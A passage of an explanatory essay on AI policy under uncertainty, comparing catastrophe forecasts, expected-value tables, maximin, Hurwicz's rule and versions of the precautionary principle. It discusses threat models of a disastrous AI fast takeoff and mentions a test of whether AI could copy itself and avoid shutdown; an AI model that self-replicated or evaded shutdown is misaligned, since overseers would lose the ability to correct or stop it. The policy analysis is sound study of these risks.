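Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe AI is powerful are more likely to go into AI research, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to go into forecasting. Forecasters judged by the logarithmic score also receive an infinite penalty if they give zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to give a higher estimate. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust surveys like the one Tokson cites, in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The most worried researchers may be the most likely to respond, and averaging the responses does not remove a bias that the respondents share.

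They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That may be a sound principle for a legislature, but anyone trying to estimate the probability has to look for errors in both directions.

### Speculative risks

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish speculative risks from others. A risk is speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero but further research could settle this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected imprecise measurements that later observations corrected. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, would mostly reflect events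 that have yet to unfold, and more study would probably not resolve it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that catastrophic misalignment resembles the asteroid, because the argument for it depends on assumptions about AI systems that researchers can investigate.

The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. A being with complete foreknowledge would assign nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0% or 100%. Both may also depend on facts unknown today, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents with their own goals.

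The line between the two kinds of risk is blurred, and the distinction makes no difference to a government that must choose today. A 2% chance that comes from poor measurement has the same effect on expected value as a 2% chance that comes from luck. The distinction matters if the government can learn more before it chooses. Suppose the probability of a disastrous fast takeoff is 25%, and a study could reveal which state is coming. The government would then choose Resilience in the slow state and Restriction in the fast one. In the worked table, this has an expected value of −162.5, compared with −171 for Hedge, the best choice without the study, so the study is worth 8.5 points. With the strong-effect payoffs it is worth 45, because choosing the right policy matters more.

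If a risk is speculative, that is a good reason to fund research on it, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but not to ignore it in the meantime. The AI Futures Project reads them as suggesting that the risk can be ignored for now, and compares this to early complacency about Covid-19, but acknowledges that they do not say so explicitly.

### Why state a number at all

Defenders of forecasting say that people who avoid giving an unreliable probability usually end up using vague words instead. Readers interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" very differently, and a writer who calls a risk negligible has made a forecast that nobody can check. Numbers also let readers see when opinion changes. Metaculus users' combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to about 70% in mid-February 2022, shortly before the invasion.

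Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people communicate so well with numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she said that her estimate of a 15% chance of AI catastrophe made her an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They think that when experts express vague fears as precise figures, policymakers take away only the vague fears.

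The defenders are nevertheless right that a government cannot avoid taking a view on the risk. If it accepts the worked table and chooses Resilience to get the best average result, it is assuming that the probability of a disastrous fast takeoff is below 16.7%, whether or not it publishes a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that claim has no reference class or precise model behind it either. Stating a number opens such a judgement to criticism but does not make it better founded, and a guess enters the expected-value formula in the same way as a measurement.

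Whether governments can legitimately act on such probabilities is a partly separate dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate many existing laws, and that governments have long acted against risks they could only estimate roughly, such as pandemics and climate change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They ask for stronger justification when a restriction responds to harm that has not yet occurred, burdens companies that did not cause it, or bypasses the normal process of government. This sliding scale is easier to defend than a flat ban on acting on contested beliefs, but officials still have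 to decide how probable a harm must be before they restrict anything.

### The sceptics and the concerned

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the disagreement with two estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe that differ by a factor of 250: 0.001 from sceptics and 0.25 from people concerned about AI. Both come from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The organisers chose the 11 people on each side for their opposing views, so the gap doesn't show how opinion divides among experts generally. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The concerned group were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

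The two groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Lohn's figures are their median estimates at the start, 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

Splitting the forecast into steps, as Tokson recommends, shows that almost all the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both groups expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Dividing the final estimates by these figures gives a chance of catastrophe, given such AI, of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Part of the disagreement is about timing, since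 the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to reduce their disagreement by only about 5%. Even if catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, a government may have to act long before research resolves the uncertainty.

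Suppose we use the two starting estimates as the probability of "fast" in the worked table and in its strong-effect version.

| Policy | Worked table, 0.1% | Worked table, 25% | Strong effect, 0.1% | Strong effect, 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Resilience | 98.9 | −175 | 98.9 | −175 |
| Hedge | 90.9 | −171 | 91.4 | −56 |
| Restriction | 39.0 | −207.5 | 39.8 | −20 |

The sceptics should choose Resilience under either set of payoffs. The concerned group should choose Hedge in the worked table and Restriction in the strong-effect version. The final estimates of 0.12% and 20% lead to the same choices.

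These results are only illustrations, because the participants forecast catastrophe by 2100, not a fast takeoff. AI could cause a catastrophe gradually, and a fast takeoff could do terrible damage without ending civilisation for a million years.

The forecasts also include guesses about policy. One of the main points of disagreement was how well society would respond to the dangers. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public. But the probability in the table should be of something the government does not control. If a forecaster thinks catastrophe is unlikely because governments will restrict AI, a government would be mistaken to cite that forecast as a reason not to restrict it.

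Some sceptics who gave low estimates were still concerned. They said even a 1% risk was high, and one thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Both probabilities would justify any safeguard whose break-even probability is below 1%.

### Equal probabilities

A government that rejects all the published estimates might treat every state as equally likely, on the grounds that it has no reason to favour any of them. With two states, this puts the probability of "fast" at 50%, at which Hedge has the highest expected value in the worked table.

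But the answer depends on how the government lists the possible states. If it divides the slow state into six, according to the decade in which AI catches up with human abilities, and keeps the payoffs the same, "fast" becomes one of seven states. Its probability falls to 14.3%, and Resilience comes out best. If the government instead divides the fast state into six, according to which company starts the takeoff, the probability of a fast takeoff rises to 85.7% and Restriction comes out best. Nothing about the world has changed in either case. Equal probabilities make sense for a fair die because its six faces are physically alike, but there is no comparable basis for choosing a list of AI futures.

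### Outcomes nobody has listed

Any such list also omits whatever its makers have not thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Drug regulators can work mostly with the first kind. They know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often a new drug causes it. With advanced AI, much of the list is missing. Analysts who look only at history are prone to what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst past event.

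Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write a detailed story of a catastrophe and a separate group of underwriters estimate how probable it is and how much damage it would do. The organisers would combine these estimates with what has actually happened, publish the result and commission another story. The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program set a precedent by asking American insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta.

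The proposal includes a mathematical model in which a random number of catastrophes occur and each causes a loss of random size. An analyst who uses only observed events leaves out the losses from every kind of disaster that has not happened yet, and adding imagined disasters reduces this error. Imagining them can also calm exaggerated fears, because a forecaster who has to consider each step in a story may find it less likely than it first seemed.

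This method assumes that underwriters can assign sensible probabilities to unprecedented events, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. It looks more promising for extending the list of states and estimating their payoffs. An insurer who knows what stands within the contaminated area can estimate the damage from the Atlanta bomb without knowing how likely such an attack is. But the writers cannot know how many catastrophes they have failed to imagine, however many stories they produce.

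### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to report their ignorance separately instead of including it in a probability. He borrows two terms from a mathematical theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is what remains possible after allowing for the evidence against it.

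A six-sided die has three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one face definitely has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because up to four faces could have one. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance. An observer asked for a probability might say 1/3, since a third of the visible faces have stars. Another might treat each hidden face as equally likely to be starred or blank, which gives 5/12.

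Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], whose parts add up to 1. *C* is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, *N* is certainty that it will not, and *I* is ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief equals *C*, and Plausibility equals *C* + *I*. To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn sets ignorance aside and calculates *C*/(*C* + *N*).

Very different views can therefore produce the same probability. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and puts catastrophe at 25%. One with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing and also arrives at 25%. The sceptics and the concerned group could also have the same Belief in catastrophe and still give different probabilities. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], for example, give 0.1% and 25%. The two groups would then agree about the evidence for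 catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the participants questions that would test this, but their arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

The distinction matters when an analyst combines experts' estimates. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If the remainders represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives a Belief and Plausibility of 4.2%. In the same case, Yager's rule, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. AI experts have often read the same arguments, so both rules may be unsuitable for combining their estimates. Lohn suggests a method closer to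 averaging when experts share evidence.

Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results and that experts would still be putting numbers on things that can't be known. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would show whether an estimate of 25% is based on knowledge or reflects a lack of it. He adds that high Plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy. Reacting to that figure alone would be hasty, because complete ignorance about any danger gives it a Plausibility of 100%.

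### Choosing with a range

Belief and Plausibility can sometimes serve as the lower and upper ends of a probability range, although Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail when sources conflict. For the expert who knows almost nothing, the range is 0.1% to 99.7%, which is too wide to rule out any of the three policies in the worked table. If the government puts the probability of a disastrous fast takeoff between 0.1% and 25%, it can rule out Restriction under the payoffs in the worked table, but it can't rule out any policy under the strong-effect payoffs.

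The government would have no good reason to pick any one figure in the range. The midpoint is about 12.6%, while the geometric mean, which is halfway between the ends in terms of ratios, is about 1.6%. Using either would mean relying on an unsupported number, which the range was meant to avoid.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Hedge fails this test in the worked table because it does 8 points worse than Resilience if takeoff is slow. Applied strictly, the test rules out any safeguard that does more harm than good if takeoff is slow, even if only the most sceptical estimate treats the risk as negligible. A worried forecaster could equally insist on policies that do well if the risk is high, and the most pessimistic estimate would then determine which policies are ruled out.

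The government still has no way to weigh one end of the range against the other. An official who judges each policy by its expected value at the most alarming probability, 25%, will choose Hedge. That rule is similar to maximin, which Tokson favours for catastrophic risks. Another official with the same information may be unwilling to give up 8 points to guard against a danger that could be tiny, and so choose Resilience.

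## Maximin: choosing the least bad worst case

An official who judges each policy at the most alarming probability still needs some upper limit, such as 25%, that others will accept. Maximin needs no probabilities at all. The decision-maker finds each policy's lowest payoff in any listed state, then chooses the policy whose lowest payoff is highest. In the notation used above, that is the policy *c* with the greatest value of

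min *w*(*c*, *s*), taken over every state *s*.

Maximin is short for "maximise the minimum". The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the idea for statistics in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945).

Every policy in the worked table does worst in a fast takeoff, where the payoffs are −1,000 for Resilience, −960 for Hedge and −950 for Restriction, so maximin picks Restriction. Compared with Hedge, Restriction gains 10 points if takeoff is fast and loses 52 if it is slow. Someone maximising expected value would accept that trade only if the probability of a fast takeoff were above 83.9%, whereas under maximin a one-point gain in the worst case would be enough. Maximin also picks Restriction in the strong-effect version, where the gain in a fast takeoff is 300 points and the loss in a slow one is still 52.

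Maximin does avoid the trouble with equal probabilities. Each policy's worst payoff stays the same however finely the government divides the slow and fast states, so the choice stays the same too.

### Rawls's three conditions

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own position in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, Rawls thought they should choose as if an enemy would assign their positions. But he wrote that maximin "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty", and he set three conditions for using it. The chooser must have little or no basis for estimating probabilities. The maximin option must guarantee a result the chooser can live with, so that gains above that level matter relatively little. And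 every other option must risk a result the chooser could not accept.

Sceptics about AI risk supply the best argument that AI meets one of Rawls's conditions for maximin, the lack of reliable probabilities. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can give a usable probability of AI catastrophe, a government cannot calculate expected value, and the condition holds. This criticism of forecasts therefore does not by itself favour leaving AI alone. In later work, however, Rawls gave the condition only a minor role and rested his case on the other two.

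If a fast takeoff could end in extinction, it is easy to argue that the alternatives to Restriction have unacceptable results, and Restriction may have one too. Maximin appealed to Rawls because it secured a tolerable minimum, but no policy in the worked table does. A government that chose Restriction there would give up 52 points in the slow state for a slightly milder catastrophe in the fast one. The strong-effect version suits Rawls's argument better, because a payoff of −200 could represent a severe setback from which society recovers.

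The hardest condition to meet is that the forgone gains matter little. Restriction gives up 60 of the 100 points that Resilience would achieve in a slow takeoff. In reality the losses could include medical advances, and Bostrom's models include the deaths of people waiting for them. Supporters of restriction can reply that a temporary limit delays most of these gains, whereas extinction rules them out permanently. That is a good reply if governments eventually lift the limit, although the delayed gains would come too late for people who die in the meantime. Hedge comes much closer to meeting the condition because it gives up only 8 points, but maximin does not pick it in the worked table.

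Rawls's choosers also decide once and can never renegotiate. Governments revise their policies all the time and can repeal a licensing law, but they can't recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters. This part of Rawls's reasoning therefore supports caution about irreversible releases more strongly than it supports a general limit on AI. The next section discusses a precautionary principle that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner has built on Rawls's conditions.

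### Tokson's case for maximin

Tokson argued in 2024 that AI is a prime candidate for maximin. In his view, when a new technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can calculate precisely, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He concluded that meaningful regulation was better than laissez-faire or a flexible wait-and-see policy. He described SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction.

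Strictly applied, maximin could require far more than SB 1047. If a ban on advanced models would make the worst case even slightly milder than safety requirements would, the rule favours the ban, however large its drawbacks. Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers thought the benefits it prevented would probably outweigh the harms. That is sensible, but it involves weighing likely benefits against likely harms, which maximin does not do.

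Maximin also has a problem with safeguards that make a catastrophe less likely but no milder, as many do. Hedge's payoff of −960 could represent a 4% chance of averting a loss of 1,000, and Restriction's −950 could represent a 5% chance. If the government lists the success and failure of safeguards as separate states, all three policies have a payoff of −1,000 when takeoff is fast and the safeguards fail, so maximin can't choose between them. For maximin to favor Restriction again, the government would have to average success and failure into a single payoff, which requires a probability. Maximin therefore gives the result Tokson wants only if regulation improves the worst outcome itself or if somebody can estimate how often regulation works.

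### Four objections

Daniel Farber (2022) notes in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, has endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, within limits. Sunstein considers four objections to the rule, beginning with the weakest.

**One objection is that the argument is trivial.** If Rawls's conditions hold, caution gives up almost nothing, and nobody needs a special rule to recommend it. If caution gives up a lot, the conditions fail and maximin loses its best defence. But there are cases in between, where officials can compare what maximin gains in the worst case with what it gives up elsewhere. They need only a rough idea of the payoffs to see that the case for Restriction is better in the strong-effect version, where giving up 52 points improves the worst case by 300, than in the worked table, where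 it improves the worst case by 10. This reply defends maximin only as an optional rule, because officials who think it gives up too much will choose something else.

Economists objected to Rawls that **maximin requires infinite aversion to risk**. Rawls himself gave an example of how badly the rule can go wrong. One option pays either 0 or *n*, and another pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, maximin favours a payment of 0.001 or 1 over a payment of 0 or 1,000. This looks absurd, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is reasonable if the chooser needs 0.001 to stay alive. Rawls compared such caution to buying insurance, which does not require an unusually timid personality. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes the chooser has probabilities and ignores them, whereas under pure Knightian uncertainty there are none.

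The objection is much stronger when the decision-maker knows a range of probabilities. In the worked table, a range of 0.1% to 25% is enough to rule out Restriction on expected value, but maximin still picks Restriction because the rule ignores the range.

**People's choices do not show that all uncertainty comes with probabilities.** The economist Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability, which their choices reveal. But a choice can reveal a belief without showing that the belief has any basis, and people's choices do not always reveal a consistent probability. Farber describes a classic experiment with two urns, one with equal numbers of red and blue balls and the other with both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer the known urn when betting on red, which suggests they think the other urn is less than half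 red. They also prefer the known urn when betting on blue, which suggests they think the other urn is more than half red.

Farber thinks this kind of caution can be reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation have completely different implications, we probably don't understand the situation, and it may differ from both models in some way nobody has considered. This is arguably true of the two camps' models of how AI will affect society.

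**Pure uncertainty is rare.** Sunstein considers this the most forceful objection to maximin. Regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, and even a rough range may settle the choice through break-even analysis. Defenders of maximin can answer that a new technology with no close precedent may be one of the rare cases. They can also appeal to Rawls's later view, which would permit caution even when the chooser knows something about the odds, as long as the guaranteed result is acceptable and the alternatives could be intolerable. For AI, the argument then depends again on how much restriction would achieve and how much would be lost by it.

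Cost matters even more because AI is one of several possible causes of catastrophe. A government that spent whatever it took to improve the worst case for engineered pandemics might have nothing left for AI, or for serious harms that are almost certain to happen.

### Catastrophe on both sides

Restriction could also cause a catastrophe. It puts powerful AI in fewer hands, and whoever controls the AI might use it to seize or keep power. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises work by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century. If that happens, an abuse of central control might be permanent. A later section examines the evidence on the dangers of restriction.

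Suppose the government adds a third state, "abuse", in which takeoff is slow but the people in charge would misuse central control of AI if they had it. Resilience gives them little to misuse and still scores 100. Hedge centralises some powers and scores 80. Restriction gives them the means to do lasting damage and scores −1,000.

| Policy | Slow | Fast | Abuse | Worst payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
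| Resilience | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Hedge | 92 | −960 | 80 | −960 |
| Restriction | 40 | −950 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Maximin now picks Hedge. If the government had listed only "slow" and "abuse", the worst payoffs would have been 100, 80 and −1,000, and maximin would have picked Resilience. Maximin can therefore recommend any of the three policies, depending on which disasters the government lists, without anyone having to say how likely those disasters are.

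The result also depends on tiny differences between catastrophes' scores. If abuse, the worst outcome under Restriction, scored −955, maximin would pick Restriction again. The choice between a moderate policy and a drastic one then depends on whether a lasting tyranny scores just above or just below −960, and nobody can compare tyranny with a disastrous takeoff that precisely.

An opponent of Hedge could then propose a fourth state, in which a government's standby powers over AI alarm a rival and start a devastating war. If Hedge scored −1,000 in that state, all three policies would have the same worst payoff, and maximin could not choose between them. An inventive critic can think of a similarly disastrous state for almost any policy. Under expected value, by contrast, a one-in-a-million chance of scoring −1,000 would lower Hedge's score by only about a thousandth of a point.

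Users of maximin therefore have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to list. This is a crude judgement about probability, because each scenario counts either fully or not at all. An official who lists a fast takeoff but excludes the war as far-fetched needs to explain why, and the explanation will probably resemble the arguments about forecasts that maximin was supposed to avoid.

### Hurwicz's compromise

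Maximin takes no account of how well things might go. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that does, for cases in which the evidence is too sparse for probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, describes it as a weighted average of each policy's best and worst payoffs. If *α* is the weight on the worst, the score is

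*α* × worst payoff + (1 − *α*) × best payoff.

Setting *α* to 1 gives maximin. Setting it to 0 gives maximax, which judges each policy only by its best payoff.

In the original worked table, with two states, Resilience scores 100 − 1,100*α*, which is its expected value formula with *α* in place of *p*. The same is true of the other policies, so the switch points are still 16.7% and 83.9%. The weight *α* represents pessimism instead of likelihood, but an official who can't defend a probability of 20% may find a pessimism weight of 20% no easier to defend.

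With more than two states, the rule no longer matches expected value. When "abuse" is included as a state, Restriction's best and worst payoffs are 40 and −1,000, both lower than Hedge's, so it scores lower than Hedge at every value of *α*. The score also depends only on the best and worst payoffs. Hedge's payoff in the abuse state could fall from 80 to −900 without changing its score, because its best payoff would still be 92 and its worst −960.

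Hurwicz proved that ignoring the payoffs between the best and the worst follows from a few principles that look harmless. The chooser's preferences are consistent, and they don't change when states are relabelled or when two states are merged, if each policy has the same payoff in both. A policy that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good overall.

Suppose policy A yields 0, 0 and 100 in three states, and policy B yields 0, 100 and 100. If we merge the states where a policy has the same outcome and then relabel them, each policy yields 0 in one state and 100 in the other, so the chooser must rank them equally. A policy that yields 0, 50 and 100 is at least as good as A and no better than B, so it must rank equally with both. In this example, only the best and worst outcomes affect the ranking.

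But B weakly dominates A, because it does better in one state and equally well in the others. According to the post, anyone who insists on preferring B will contradict the other principles. Dominitz and Manski found that almost all researchers accept that preference. A chooser who keeps it has to give up the idea that merging and relabelling states never matters. One way is to give each state its own weight, but this is very close to giving it a probability.

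### Farber's advice to regulators

Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool" when precaution is expensive, and sees several attractions in a rule of Hurwicz's kind, known as *α*-maxmin. It would require officials to answer three questions. What is the best case plausible enough to consider? What is the worst? How optimistic or pessimistic should they be in balancing the two? If one model predicted $1 billion of harm from a decision and another predicted $10 billion, officials who put a weight of 70% on the worse model would act as if the harm were $7.3 billion. (Farber would first adjust both figures for aversion to risk.)

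Farber calls the resulting approach *α*-precaution. Unlike most versions of the precautionary principle, it guards against losing the best case as well as suffering the worst. For AI, where the best case might be extremely good, officials following it would favor strong restrictions only if they were very pessimistic or expected the restrictions to work well.

Farber sees transparency as the main advantage. The arithmetic is simple enough for politicians and the public to follow, and the choice of *α* is openly a value judgement, which elected officials are entitled to make. They have less standing to choose a probability without evidence, because a probability is a claim about the world. But if *α* reflects only the official's attitude, it should stay the same when METR or anyone else finds new evidence of a fast takeoff. The economist Nicholas Stern, whom Farber quotes, would let the weight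 reflect hunches about which probabilities are more plausible. That makes the rule more responsive to such evidence but makes the value judgement harder to separate from the forecast.

Farber mentions a variant that adds the expected value of the better-understood middle outcomes to the average. This would correct some of the neglect of middle outcomes that Hurwicz's theorem shows, but only where officials have reasonable probabilities for them. He doesn't claim that any of these methods is best for every decision. He wants agencies to explain which one they used and why, and he suggests adapting the rules on uncertainty in environmental impact statements, because agencies and courts already know them.

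Farber was criticizing the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis discussed earlier. It told agencies to present several scenarios when they could not estimate probabilities, but did not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. The White House budget office issued a new version in 2023. It reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, so Farber's criticism applies again.

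### Quotas instead of a ban

A regulator can guard against the worst case without stopping a technology. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator overseeing a firm whose technology may turn out to be beneficial or harmful. The regulator and the firm initially assign the same probability to the technology being harmful. The firm learns more as it develops the technology, but the regulator can't observe what the firm learns and doesn't know how quickly or reliably it learns. The firm also wants to go further than the regulator would, perhaps because other people would bear part of the harm. The regulator looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across the ways the firm might learn.

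The solution is a fixed tax on taking part and a hard quota on how far development may go. Below the quota, the firm pays nothing extra for further development, so the tax doesn't distort its response to bad news. If the firm becomes worried enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. At the quota, the firm has to stop, however confident it is.

The quota protects society from a firm that has become slightly too confident that its technology is safe. A long period without accidents can produce this confidence even when the technology is dangerous. Suppose the firm gains 1 point per unit of development if the technology is safe and loses 1 point per unit if it is harmful. A firm that is 51% sure of safety expects to gain 0.02 points per unit, so it wants to expand without limit. Society gets the same benefit if the technology is safe, but if it is harmful society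 loses *l* + 0.01*l*² points from *l* units, so without a quota its possible loss has no limit. At the same 51% probability, society's expected payoff is slightly positive at 2 units, −47 at 100 units and −4,880 at 1,000 units.

Koh and Sanguanmoo stress that their approach doesn't require holding back technological progress forever. If the regulator is learning too, the quota should allow more development when the regulator grows confident and less when it grows worried. The model supports the regulatory sandboxes that many countries use for financial technology, in which firms can test new products within limits.

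In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let both the firm and the regulator learn from the passage of time and from using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's model includes only learning from the passage of time, and Gans's includes only learning from use. In this model, the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that rises over time at a pace that depends on what the regulator has learned. In each period, the cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. If the firm expands more slowly than the cap allows, society is at least as well off on average, because waiting preserves the chance to stop if bad news arrives.

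This speed limit is also the only time-consistent policy among those with the best guarantee, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Time-consistency means that the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would clearly be better from then on. A firm therefore can't gain by pushing ahead in the hope that the regulator will change its mind.

Koh and Sanguanmoo arrive at a cap rather than a ban because they apply worst-case reasoning only to what the firm knows and, in some versions, what it wants. The regulator still assigns a probability to the technology being harmful. If it also applied maximin there, it would choose a ban, because any development would have a negative worst-case payoff and no development would have a payoff of zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge some tension in using expected value for one kind of uncertainty and the worst case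 for another.

Their results are therefore more useful to a government that has a rough probability of disaster but doesn't trust AI companies to report what they know. A cap that rises only as the regulator learns could slow even a fast takeoff to the government's pace, if the government could enforce it on every developer, including those abroad. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out this enforcement problem.

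## The precautionary principle: acting before harm is proved

A government can use maximin to choose a policy, but not to decide how much evidence of a threat it needs before acting. The precautionary principle mainly addresses this second question. It is a family of principles that permit or require protective action before scientists have established harm, and people who argue about it often have different versions in mind. The principle developed in environmental law from the 1980s.

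### Three versions

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective measures against "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.

Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), authorities may act once a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" that a danger to health or the environment exceeds what their society's chosen level of protection allows. Their measures must be proportionate and open to review, "must not aim at zero risk", and must be based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.

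The most demanding version makes innovators prove that what they are doing is safe. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), adopted at a conference in Wisconsin, places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" when the activity threatens health or the environment.

| Version | Threshold of harm | Threshold of evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
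| Uncertainty is no excuse | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, with no minimum stated | Do not delay cost-effective measures because of uncertainty |
| Uncertainty permits action | Danger beyond the level of protection society has chosen | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Proportionate, reviewable measures, or none |
| The proponent must prove safety | Any threat of harm | Some causal links may be unproven | Take precautions until the proponent proves safety |

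If we extend these texts from health and the environment to AI, a disastrous fast takeoff easily meets all their thresholds of harm, but they would still call for different responses from a government.

Under the Rio Declaration's wording, officials could reject safeguards for not being cost-effective, but not merely because nobody has proved that a fast takeoff is coming. In the worked table, moving from Resilience to Hedge loses 0.2 points in the slow state for every point gained in the fast state. Moving from Hedge to Restriction loses 5.2 points for every point gained, which is hard to call cost-effective. Under the strong-effect payoffs, the move to Restriction loses only about 0.17 points for every point gained, so the declaration's wording could support it.

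The European Commission's version of the principle would start with a scientific evaluation, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic. Officials would not need a probability estimate or the agreement of most experts, because the Commission wants them to consider minority views from credible and reputable scientists. They could respond with anything from a research programme to a ban, or do nothing. Any restriction would be provisional, but it could last for years because it would stay in place until the science improved, with no fixed end date.

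Under the Wingspread version, a developer would have to prove that its next model could not help start a disastrous takeoff. No existing test can prove this, so the rule would amount to Restriction, regardless of that option's payoffs. A bill in Hawaii's legislature proposed such a burden of proof for AI. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* attacks it as a sure way to kill new technology.

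Putting the burden of proof on the innovator works for some products. In the EU, companies must show that drugs, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that authorities can extend this requirement to other products only case by case. A drug company can meet the requirement because trials on volunteers reveal many side effects before the drug goes on sale. AI developers have no equivalent trial for a takeoff, since a test small enough to be safe might not show what happens when thousands of AI systems do research together. A government could accept less than proof, such as good results on agreed tests, but then the rule's strictness would depend on the choice of tests and pass marks.

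### Gardiner's gunshot and Sunstein's catastrophes

Two well-known attempts to improve the principle limit it to catastrophes. Stephen Gardiner's 2006 version starts with a choice. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might reasonably choose A. If you have no idea of the chances, B looks much wiser, because it gives up only $50 to rule out being shot.

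Gardiner generalised this into the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, which recommends precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions for maximin hold. He adds that the threat must be in some sense "realistic", so that an opponent can't defeat a policy by inventing a far-fetched disaster.

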